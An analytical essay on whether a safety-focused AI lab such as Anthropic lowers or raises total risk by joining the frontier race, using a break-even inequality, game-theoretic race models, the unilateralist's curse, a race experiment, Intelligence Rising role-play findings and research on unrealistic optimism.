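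Karnofsky drew this lesson from campaigns for farm animals. When activists asked grocers and fast-food chains to sell only cage-free eggs, many soon agreed, because the change helped the animals and cost the companies little. He told 80,000 Hours that such work aims to make the situation better, not to make it good, and that he sees no way to reach low risk without government policy. The comparison also shows that this kind of influence is limited, because rivals who adopt only cheap measures will not copy expensive ones, such as keeping a profitable model off the market.

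Inexpensive safety measures can even raise the risk. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but unsafe enough to harm society. A careless company that would have held back an unreliable model might release it after borrowing a careful lab's methods. In such cases the careful lab's influence reduces *b* and could make it negative.

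Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts more weight on research, and gives four reasons why that research needs large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how each method changes as models grow. Finally, Anthropic expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only people who have them will be able to prove it. *The Checklist*, an essay on what success in Anthropic's safety work would involve, concludes that staying close to the frontier is "perhaps our top priority", subject to safety constraints.

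Because this kind of research involves a lab in the race, Anthropic tried to limit the harm by not publishing most of its capabilities work. It also delayed releasing Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, then released Claude to the public only when other companies' public models were closer to it in capability.

In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the document, Matuschak found it unpersuasive. He objected that Anthropic barely discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, all of whom would be under pressure to speed up, and did not explain why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. These objections concern the size of *a* and *b*. Anthropic had given good reasons to think its research would be useful, but no reason to think the benefit would outweigh the harm from a faster race.

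### Who would be left if the careful stayed out

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that many AI developers do not want to slow down, because they do not believe in the risks or do not care about them. He was disputing the view, held by many critics, that every lab would like to slow down but hurries because the others do, so that a lab that joins the race is part of the problem. He said this was "not at all what's going on in AI". If Anthropic left the race, he said, these developers would be pleased to have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting. Even if everyone who shared his fears refused to have anything to do with AI companies, he would expect "a slight slowing down". Karnofsky would like AI progress to be slower, but he thinks that slowing it this way would do more harm than good, because the people who stayed would be the ones who worried least.

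In another invented example of this selection, five labs have equal chances of leading. Each of the two careful labs carries a 10% risk if it leads, and each of the three careless labs carries a 20% risk, so the total risk is 16%. If the two careful labs close, the total rises to 20%, unless the calmer race makes the other three safer. The closures would lower the total only if the calmer race cut the remaining labs' risk by more than a fifth.

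Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by imagining the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and feels worse about the version without it. He warns that anyone who tries this must also imagine what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of arguments that rely on the company taking good actions that would cripple its business.

The argument was weaker when there were fewer labs. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that around 2019 to 2021 the field consisted mainly of DeepMind, OpenAI and then Anthropic, and that the leaders of all three were worried about AI. If one had held back, the others might have too. Karnofsky agreed that abstaining would have slowed progress more ten years earlier, but only moderately. He also thought the extra time would have been worth less, because people were not doing much with the time they had. The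 argument is a better defense of staying in the race in 2025 than of starting a lab in 2015 or 2021, because each new lab helped crowd the field, which now makes abstaining look pointless.

Another problem is that careful people disagree about which lab is the careful one. In an 80,000 Hours interview in 2023, Wiblin told Karnofsky that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had supporters who wanted it in the lead. If each group joins its favorite, all three labs speed up and the safest gains no advantage. Karnofsky answered that all three might be better than the alternatives. He added that if 60% of these people chose one lab, 30% another and 10% the third, the result would probably still be good, as long as their opinions correlated somewhat with the truth.

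Suppose there is no correlation. Founders sincerely believe their labs are half as risky as their rivals', but new labs are on average no safer than old ones. Then *k* in the inequality is really 1. With the other numbers from the first example, a new lab's entry raises the total risk from 20% to 21.5%.

### How the inevitability premise can fulfill itself

The calculation assumes that someone will build powerful AI whatever the entrant does. People who believe this can help make it true, because rivals who see them preparing for a race may prepare too. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. The risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have a strong reason to rush if the other country is certain to, but if it would hold back, rushing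 adds 40 percentage points of risk. Both countries rushing and both holding back can each be rational, and which one happens depends largely on what each country expects of the other.

On these numbers, rushing carries a 50% risk of extinction if you are certain to win. If you hold back and the other side rushes with probability *p*, the risk is 60% × *p* + 10% × (1 − *p*), which is below 50% whenever *p* is below 80%. Someone who cared only about extinction should therefore hold back if doing so gave more than a one-in-five chance that the other side would too. The break-even inequality leaves out this possibility because it holds *r* fixed, although a decision to stay out might help to bring about a world in which nobody rushes.

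Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, complains in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who work on AI safety respond to enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but tend to dismiss slowing down AI without much thought. According to one reader's summary, the piece also models a situation that sounds like a reason to race, but in which the best choice is to go as slowly as possible.

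The best reply is that some developers will race regardless. Carlsmith accepts that a developer who thinks the risks are imaginary may rush whatever others do, and may not want a general slowdown. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he would be very surprised if Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or the people developing AI in China secretly wanted to slow down, and embarrassed if it turned out that most people in the field did.

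Since then, more people in the field have said openly that they want to be able to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes a 2026 letter in which employees of frontier labs called for the ability to pace the frontier, meaning to deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities. Amodei, several other founders of Anthropic, and people at OpenAI signed it. Signing a letter takes little effort, and the signers asked for the ability to slow down without promising to use it. The letter also doesn't show what Musk or Zuckerberg wants. But it does show that the wish to slow down extends beyond one careful company, which makes Karnofsky's picture of the race less certain than it was in 2025.

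The claim that AI is inevitable also leaves open when it will arrive. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, believes people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it, and proposes a delay until 2040. It also thinks the US government could make American companies pace their work now, with almost no preparation. If people can still choose whether AI arrives in 2030 or 2040, a founder who says "it is coming anyway" has answered only part of the objection.

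### If every developer is too dangerous

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, it hardly matters which lab is more careful. Suppose the risk is 98% with a rival in the lead and 96% with the careful lab in the lead. Then *k* is about 0.98, and the entry of a careful lab with a 25% chance of leading lowers the total risk only if its net race effect is below 0.7%. Even with no race effect, its entry would lower the total risk by only half a percentage point, while a campaign with a 1% chance of stopping every developer would lower it by almost a full point.

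The same reasoning also applies to people who are much less pessimistic. In the easiest and hardest of the three scenarios in "Core Views", careful and careless labs succeed or fail together, so *k* is close to 1. It can be much lower only in the middle scenario. The comparative safety premise therefore requires the problem to be of roughly intermediate difficulty, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not know how difficult the problem was.

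A common reply is that if the pessimists are right, nothing anyone does will matter much, so people should act as though the pessimists are wrong. Wiblin put this argument to Karnofsky in the 2023 80,000 Hours interview and said it seemed suspicious. Karnofsky partly agreed. He thought the reasoning was acceptable if the hopeful view had about an even chance of being right, but he agreed with Yudkowsky that people should act according to the world they think they are in.

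He answered that he thought it much less likely than not that doom was certain. Systems of roughly human ability might be fairly safe even without a scientific breakthrough, partly by luck, and could then help with the harder problems that follow. In that case, every small improvement would matter, including having a slightly safer developer in the lead.

This answers someone who is unsure whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right. The argument for ignoring their scenario is still bad, because it assumes that a lab's choices would make no difference in it. If only a halt could save humanity, a lab that attracted more investment and made a halt harder would do great harm. A founder who gives that scenario a 20% chance has to weight that harm at 20% in the calculation.

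### Other uses of the same people and money

An organization that stays out of the race can do something else instead. Let *d* be the proportional cut in risk that the same people and money could achieve in policy work or independent research. Entry is then the better choice only if

*s*(1 − *k*) − (1 − *s*)(*a* − *b*) > *d*.

In the favorable version of the first example, where *k* is 0.5, the left side is 0.05. Entry still lowers the risk, but any alternative that cuts it by more than 5% is better.

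A defender can answer that most of the money was never available for anything else, because investors who put billions of dollars into an AI company expect a return, and few would have given the same sum to a policy institute. A company can also spend some of that money on safety research that no donor would have funded. This is a good answer about money, but it does not cover people, because a gifted safety researcher who helps run a frontier lab cannot also work full time on a treaty or for a regulator.

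Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who worry most about AI, which could encourage groupthink and make them less willing to criticize the company. He counts this among the reasons Anthropic might do more harm than good. But he does not think everyone should work on restraining AI development. In his view, a pause is useful mainly because it gives researchers time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do that research. He adds that labs can also support restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger and backing suitable regulation. A reader of his post replied that Carlsmith could achieve more as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty.

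The size of *d* also depends on what outsiders can do. If companies give independent evaluators the kind of access that Amodei has promised, *d* will rise and the case for founding another lab will weaken.

### Imposing a risk in order to reduce it

Some critics reject this reasoning altogether because they hold that nobody may impose a serious risk of death on everyone alive, even to reduce the total risk. Some compare it to murder, arguing that if several people are planning to kill a man, you may not try to kill him yourself on the grounds that your attempt is more likely to fail. They add that firm moral rules exist partly because people calculate badly, especially when the answer they want would let them do something profitable.

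Defenders of the labs reply that the comparison leaves out the reason for entering the race. The victim in an ordinary case lives if you do nothing, but here he may well die anyway, and your taking part might save him. Defenders also point out that people do not usually expect a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. The critics answer that the existence of other would-be killers does not make murder permissible, and that nobody has shown that a catastrophe is coming anyway. They add that believing a catastrophe is inevitable keeps people from feeling responsible for causing it, as with a general who is convinced that war is coming whatever he does.

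This disagreement is partly about facts. If governments could stop every lab, the claim that someone will build the technology regardless is false, and the excuse fails even for people who judge actions only by their consequences. If nobody can stop the other labs, the disagreement is purely moral, and no estimate of *k* can settle whether it is worse to cause a disaster than to let someone else cause a more likely one.

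Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He believes that private companies should not be able to gamble with everyone's life, and that a wiser world would not allow any company, Anthropic included, to try to build superintelligence with present knowledge. But he does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone while others carry on. He thinks a time may come when it should leave the race unilaterally, and wishes he were more confident that it would. This position is consistent but demanding. A company that excuses its conduct by saying that nobody is stopping its rivals has a duty to support rules that would stop them all, because opposing such rules helps preserve the situation it uses as an excuse.

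### Which inputs anyone has estimated

The average risk, *r*, has been estimated most often, and the estimates vary widely. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the odds of things going well were roughly even if the world stayed as reckless as it was. Carlsmith says only that the risk is a double-digit percentage. In the 2023 interview, Karnofsky described Yudkowsky's position as a 98% or 99% chance of doom. But *r* cancels out of the break-even condition, so these disagreements alone do not show whether a lab should enter the race.

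The available values for *k* are little more than illustrations. Carlsmith's figures of 50% and 60% for his two countries would give a *k* of 0.83. In an online argument about Anthropic, one participant imagined someone at the company who put the risk at 15% if Anthropic built AGI and 30% if another company did, which would give a *k* of 0.5. With a 25% chance of leading and a net race effect of 10%, a *k* of 0.5 favors entry, while 0.83 counts against it. Wiblin described Anthropic in 2025 as one of "maybe five top players", so a crude guess at its *s* would be 20%.

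People who have tried to judge the race effect have mostly estimated time instead of risk. Karnofsky expects only a slight slowdown if everyone who shares his fears leaves the field. Another participant in the online argument guessed that AGI would arrive five to ten years later if only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped, because other developers mostly follow their lead. Neither estimate can go straight into the inequality, because five extra years might reduce the risk a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how well researchers and governments used them.

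Nobody seems to have published a number for *b*, the effect of a careful lab's good influence on its rivals. One critic of Anthropic came closest, guessing that it does about 75 units of net harm for each dollar it spends, compared with 100 for an average AI company. The critic thought a superintelligence under Anthropic's control would be a little less likely to kill everyone than one under anybody else's, but still concluded that the company made matters worse by adding to the competition. Carlsmith also thinks Anthropic takes safety more seriously than some of its competitors, but unlike the critic, he expects the good it does to outweigh its effect on the race.

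## Models of AI races and experiments that test them

The race effect in the break-even condition is a number that somebody has to guess. Game theorists have tried to explain where the effect comes from. In their models, each developer chooses how careful to be, or how fast to go, given what the others are doing. The modeler then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing only its own. Researchers have also put people into artificial races to see how they behave.

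### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short model that much of the later work on AI races cites. It appeared as a journal article in 2016.

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

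The size of *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *μ* is large, the most capable team usually wins however many precautions it takes. If *μ* is close to zero, a team can get ahead only by being less careful than the others, and in equilibrium no team takes precautions.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the harm the team sees in that success, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

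Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and that there are *n* teams. A team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01/*μ*. Each extra win is worth its safety level times *e*, because that is the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. On the other hand, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster one percentage point more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

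safety level = *μ* / (*en*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams settle at a safety level of 0.5 and five teams at 0.2.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas for *μ* = 1.

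| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every column, except when *μ* is high and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors.

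More information also makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has to cut corners to have any chance of winning, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut them to stay ahead. If skill matters twice as much (*μ* = 2), two teams with full enmity have no risk of disaster when neither knows either team's capability, a 33% risk when each knows only its own, and a 42% risk when each knows both.

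### Distrust acts like enmity

A founder can have enmity toward a rival even with the best intentions. OpenAI's founders feared an "AGI dictatorship" under a rival. Someone with that fear regards the rival's technical success as nearly as bad as an accident, which in the model is an enmity close to 1.

A founder may also not mind a rival succeeding but think the rival careless. The published model doesn't cover this case, but it is easy to add. Two teams with *μ* = 0.5 and no enmity both take full precautions, and nothing goes wrong. Suppose each then comes to believe, wrongly, that the same precautions would work only half as well in the other's hands. Each team now sees winning as better than losing by an amount equal to half its own safety level, as it would if enmity were 0.5. Both teams drop to a safety level of 0.5, and half of all such races end in disaster.

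The belief that AI is safer if one's own lab builds it can raise the risk from every lab that holds it, including the one that really is safer. A lab that thinks its rival is careless has a reason to take more risks in order to win, whether or not it is right about the rival. If the rival thinks the same of the lab, it has the same reason to take more risks.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, cites their result in arguing that labs should test each other's models and tell each other about accidents and near misses. He adds that fear of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, may hold labs back.

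### The contest for prizes and the hazard borne by others

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines speed instead of safety levels. In the model, three identical labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

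Having a powerful model is dangerous, and so is training a more powerful one. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both dangers. A slower lab therefore has more of this knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger from the models it already has. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all of them.

In this model, labs go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. First, they are competing for a commercial prize. Gan sets the value of a head start so that a lab one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three. Its gain is the other labs' loss, so the industry gains nothing from hurrying. Second, a lab that speeds up puts all three businesses at risk but considers only the risk to its own, which Gan calls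 the hazard externality.

He compares the two by asking how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. He measures danger as accumulated hazard, on a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe is about 1.39. Labs deciding together would accept another month if it removed 0.0025, which is simply the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A lab racing on its own requires

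*n*δ + *κ*(*n* − 1)*π*,

where *n* is the number of labs, δ the discount rate, *κ* the value of a head start and *π* the prize's share of what the industry is worth. With Gan's numbers this is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083, which is 33 times as much. The contest accounts for 0.075 of it.

| Case | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
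|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No reward for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If every lab has to give 25% of its computing power to safety research, the probability of catastrophe under racing falls from 75.0% to 53.6%. The drop is limited partly because the labs respond by racing harder and put all their remaining computing power into capabilities. If the labs also agree on a common pace, the probability is 4.1%, compared with 5.8% for a common pace with the usual 5% on safety. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed, will not slow the race.

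One lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds all three labs. If one lab cuts its capabilities research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the same cut would achieve if all three had to make it. If one lab cuts to 10% instead, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do.

The fall from 75% to 57% is the effect of a lab holding back when it is already in the race. A defender of careful labs could argue that this is a large reduction for one company to achieve, but it doesn't measure the effect of entering the race. Gan's model gives a 53% risk with two racing labs. If a third lab joined them and then practically stopped its capabilities research, the risk would be 57%, so its entry would not have lowered the risk. The comparison is rough because it depends on how Gan scales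 the hazard when the number of labs changes.

All these figures follow from numbers that Gan chose. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities, and then set the value of a head start to make this an equilibrium. The model can't show that racing is 75% dangerous, because that figure is one of its inputs.

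His sensitivity tests show which conclusions depend on these choices:

- If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.
- If a head start matters half as much, racing labs spend only 8% on capabilities and the risk is 49%. If it matters twice as much, they spend 95% and the risk is 81%.
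- If safety research is a quarter less productive, the risk under racing is 89%. If it taught nobody anything, neither racing labs nor coordinated ones would slow down at all.
- If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, or the full-speed risk is below about 12%, no value of a head start makes labs choose the assumed racing speed.

Which of the two causes matters more also depends on the order in which they are removed. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and coordination, but removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39%. With the lower risk of 25%, these figures are 69% and 20%. Coordination is safer than racing in every case Gan reports, so the direction of the result is much more robust than its size.

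*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety toward speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. This matches the position of people at the labs who would prefer that nobody built superintelligence yet but build toward it because others do. The model also offers some support for adding a careful developer, since this improves welfare in some conditions, but the developer it adds is a public one, not a private firm.

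### The most optimistic group decides

The models so far assume that developers are selfish. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful project can go ahead even if everyone able to start it wants only the common good. In its model, several groups each judge, independently and with some random error, whether a project would do more good than harm. If any one of them can start it alone, the most optimistic group's judgment determines whether it goes ahead.

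If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose another frontier lab would do harm, and five groups are considering starting one, each with a 20% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one enters is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, even though on average four of the five would judge correctly.

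Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became one of the country's worst pests.

AI labs fit the model imperfectly. Their founders' judgments are not independent, because many of them worked together and debated the same arguments with the same people. If they all made exactly the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong entry would stay at 20%, so with these numbers 67% is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. The model also assumes that a project has the same value whoever undertakes it, which founders who think their own lab is unusually safe deny. But their estimates of their own safety are subject to the same selection. The people who start a careful lab will tend to be those who, among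 everyone who could have started one, rated their own carefulness most highly. On average they will have rated it too highly, even if the whole group was unbiased.

One remedy is for each group to ask whether it would still go ahead if it knew that all the others had decided not to. In a numerical example from Bostrom and colleagues, if there is only one group, it should proceed whenever it estimates the value of going ahead to be above zero. With two groups, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error in the estimate. Few founders have probably applied a standard this strict, although Anthropic's founders had colleagues, such as Christiano, who shared their fears and still didn't start a frontier lab.

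The groups could also vote. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among those able to carry out a project may be skewed, because people who thought it a bad idea never acquired the means to do it. A vote among frontier labs on how fast to develop AI would have the same problem.

The curse also works in reverse, because one group can spoil a plan that needs everyone's cooperation if it wrongly thinks the plan is harmful. An agreement to slow down is such a plan, so a single overconfident developer could be enough to start a race and to keep it going.

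One objection is that progress often comes from people who ignore the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of the officials who could have done so presumably disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that other pressures may have discouraged independent action so strongly in the past that the unilateralist's curse did some good by offsetting them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that those pressures are as strong as ever, listing conformity, group loyalty, the punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things. This is a fair point about whistleblowers but less convincing about AI labs, since investors have backed even Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing.

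### An experiment with 172 pairs

Most evidence about AI races is theoretical. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in one. The experiment paired participants recruited online, and each person played a company in a race for technological supremacy.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Each player earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last of the race. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. If they were tied, they split the prize.

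Only winners risked a setback, which would make them lose everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, and one who had chosen it in half the rounds faced half that risk. The maximum was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 61 each if the maximum risk is 10%, but only about 7 if it is 90%. Even in the 90% group, a player can beat an opponent who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe once, which wins the whole prize at a 10% risk of a setback. As in Armstrong's model, a player can therefore gain a lot by being slightly less careful than a rival.

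The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round. They chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was either 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its difference from the other two was modest (about a third of a standard deviation).

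The findings about competition come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after these predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that players copied their opponents. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. However, the effect was weaker in the preregistered statistical model, which allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, and it just missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057).

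The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The experiment is therefore better evidence that carelessness spreads between competitors than that falling behind causes it.

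The participants played for a few pounds. Their choices could not hurt anyone else, which Fernández Domingos and Han list as a limitation of their study. Real developers might be more careful because they have reputations, staff and regulators to consider, or less careful because they impose most of the risk on other people. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the same game to more than two companies and has frontier language models play it. The models followed more extreme policies than the human players did.

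### The *Intelligence Rising* games

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing exercise in which teams act as governments and AI companies competing to develop radically transformative AI. It is much richer and much less controlled than the experiment. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* what three facilitators learned from 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

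The companies generally ended up racing each other. Players running companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, so a plan to get there first and alone would usually have failed. Teams rarely cooperated unless a government made them, and deception was common even when they had agreed to slow down. The facilitators concluded that good outcomes "almost always require coordination" between players with strong reasons to compete.

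Nobody had told the players to be hypocritical, so the gap between what their companies told governments and what they did internally is suggestive. But the players were acting as they thought an AI company would, and some had probably read about AI races. The findings also come from the facilitators' own recollections, collected by an outside interviewer, and one purpose of the game is to make players aware of the dangers of advanced AI. The games show how a race among intelligent people can go wrong, but not how often a real one would.

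### What the models and games leave out

These models don't include an unusually careful lab, which is their largest omission for the question of whether such a lab should join a race. The teams in Armstrong's model and the labs in Gan's differ in luck or speed, but not in how much they care about safety or how good they are at it. The models therefore bear on the race premise but not on the comparative safety premise. They can show that one more ordinary lab makes a race worse, but whether an unusually careful one would make up for that depends on how much safer it is, which is *k* in the break-even condition.

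These models also leave out most of the influence that Anthropic hopes to have through what it calls a "race to the top". Precautions always slow a team down in Armstrong's model, so its rivals never have a reason to copy them. A safety technique that takes few resources, or that customers want, could spread without any agreement, but the model can't represent this. Gan comes closest when he considers labs that publish all their capabilities findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. He adds that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too.

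Most of the models also omit governments, employees and customers. *Intelligence Rising* includes governments, which were usually slow and reacted to events, but were also the main source of cooperation.

### When a secure lead allows more caution

The best formal argument for putting a careful lab in front comes from the same model that shows how races erode caution. Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the runner-up trails the leader by a margin Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is *L*, overtaking gives the runner-up at best *L* − Δ, and staying behind gives it *L*(1 − *e*), the value it places on the leader's success. It will stay behind as long as *L* is no higher than

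Δ / *e*.

Armstrong and colleagues derive a safety level for the leader that rises with its lead and falls as the runner-up's enmity grows. A leader with a lead of 0.2 can take full precautions if the runner-up's enmity is 0.2 or less. If the enmity is 0.5, the leader has to drop to a safety level of 0.4, and if it is 1, to 0.2.

How careful the leader can be depends on the runner-up's enmity, meaning how much the runner-up fears the leader's success, however good the leader's intentions are. To be equally careful, a lab that its competitors regard as reckless or as a would-be dictator needs a much longer lead than one they trust.

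In Armstrong's model each team chooses only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Each firm cares only about itself. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

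If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A leader that isn't too far beyond what is safe will then stop and let its rival catch up, after which both move forward at the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a leader slightly ahead does best to slow down if its rival will also slow down after catching up. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by continuing to race.

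The difference is only about 1.5%, which helps the defenders' case. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier to sustain if firms count any of the losses a disaster would cause to society. With a difference this small, a leader that gave even a little weight to other people's lives might slow down when a purely selfish one would not.

Taken together, the models suggest that a lead allows more caution under these conditions:

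1. The lead is large compared with the runner-up's fear of the leader's success.
2. Both sides can see how far apart they are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when labs develop systems in secret before releasing them, a firm can build up a large advantage before its rival can respond. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms can then keep to a safe pace only if the delay before release is short.
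3. Waiting makes the next system safer. If safety research is too far behind, the leader in their model races on, even at the cost of a possible disaster.
4. The rival will slow down too once it catches up, or the leader can finish its safety work before then. A leader that pauses uses up its lead.
5. The rival can't steal the lead. Theft of AI models or of the methods behind them was among the most common events in *Intelligence Rising*, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

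The second condition seems to contradict Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, but the two models differ in what teams can do with that information. Armstrong's teams make a single choice, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other later, so each has a reason not to cut corners while its rival can observe it.

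Even when all five conditions hold, the argument favors having a secure leader, not necessarily one's own lab. In both models the leader is careful because a disaster would ruin it too. To prefer their own lab, founders must also argue that the other possible leaders wouldn't use their lead to be careful, perhaps because they don't believe in the danger. Karnofsky says this about several of them, and if he is right, it matters a good deal who leads.

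The argument is also a reason not to join the race in order to win it. In Armstrong's model, the average margin between the best team and the next is *μ*/(*n* + 1), which is a third of *μ* with two teams and a sixth with five. Each new lab that enters hoping for a secure lead makes one less likely for anyone. A lab that accepts the argument and is behind a reasonably careful leader should stop competing and help that leader stay ahead. OpenAI promised something like this in its Charter, which Felstead quotes. It said that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

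## Experiments on favourable self-comparison and felt control

A lab can keep a promise to help a careful rival finish first only if it can recognize such a rival. Both this promise and the comparative safety premise depend on founders comparing their own organization fairly with others. Psychologists have studied such comparisons for about fifty years, mostly in students and members of the public rather than people who build AI.

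### Why one's own risk looks smaller

Neil Weinstein set the pattern for this research in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980). He asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. The events included good ones, such as owning a home, and bad ones, such as having a heart attack before 40. On average, students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Although any one student could have been right, students cannot on average have better chances than their classmates. The students were especially optimistic about misfortunes they thought people could control, and about those that brought to mind a typical victim.

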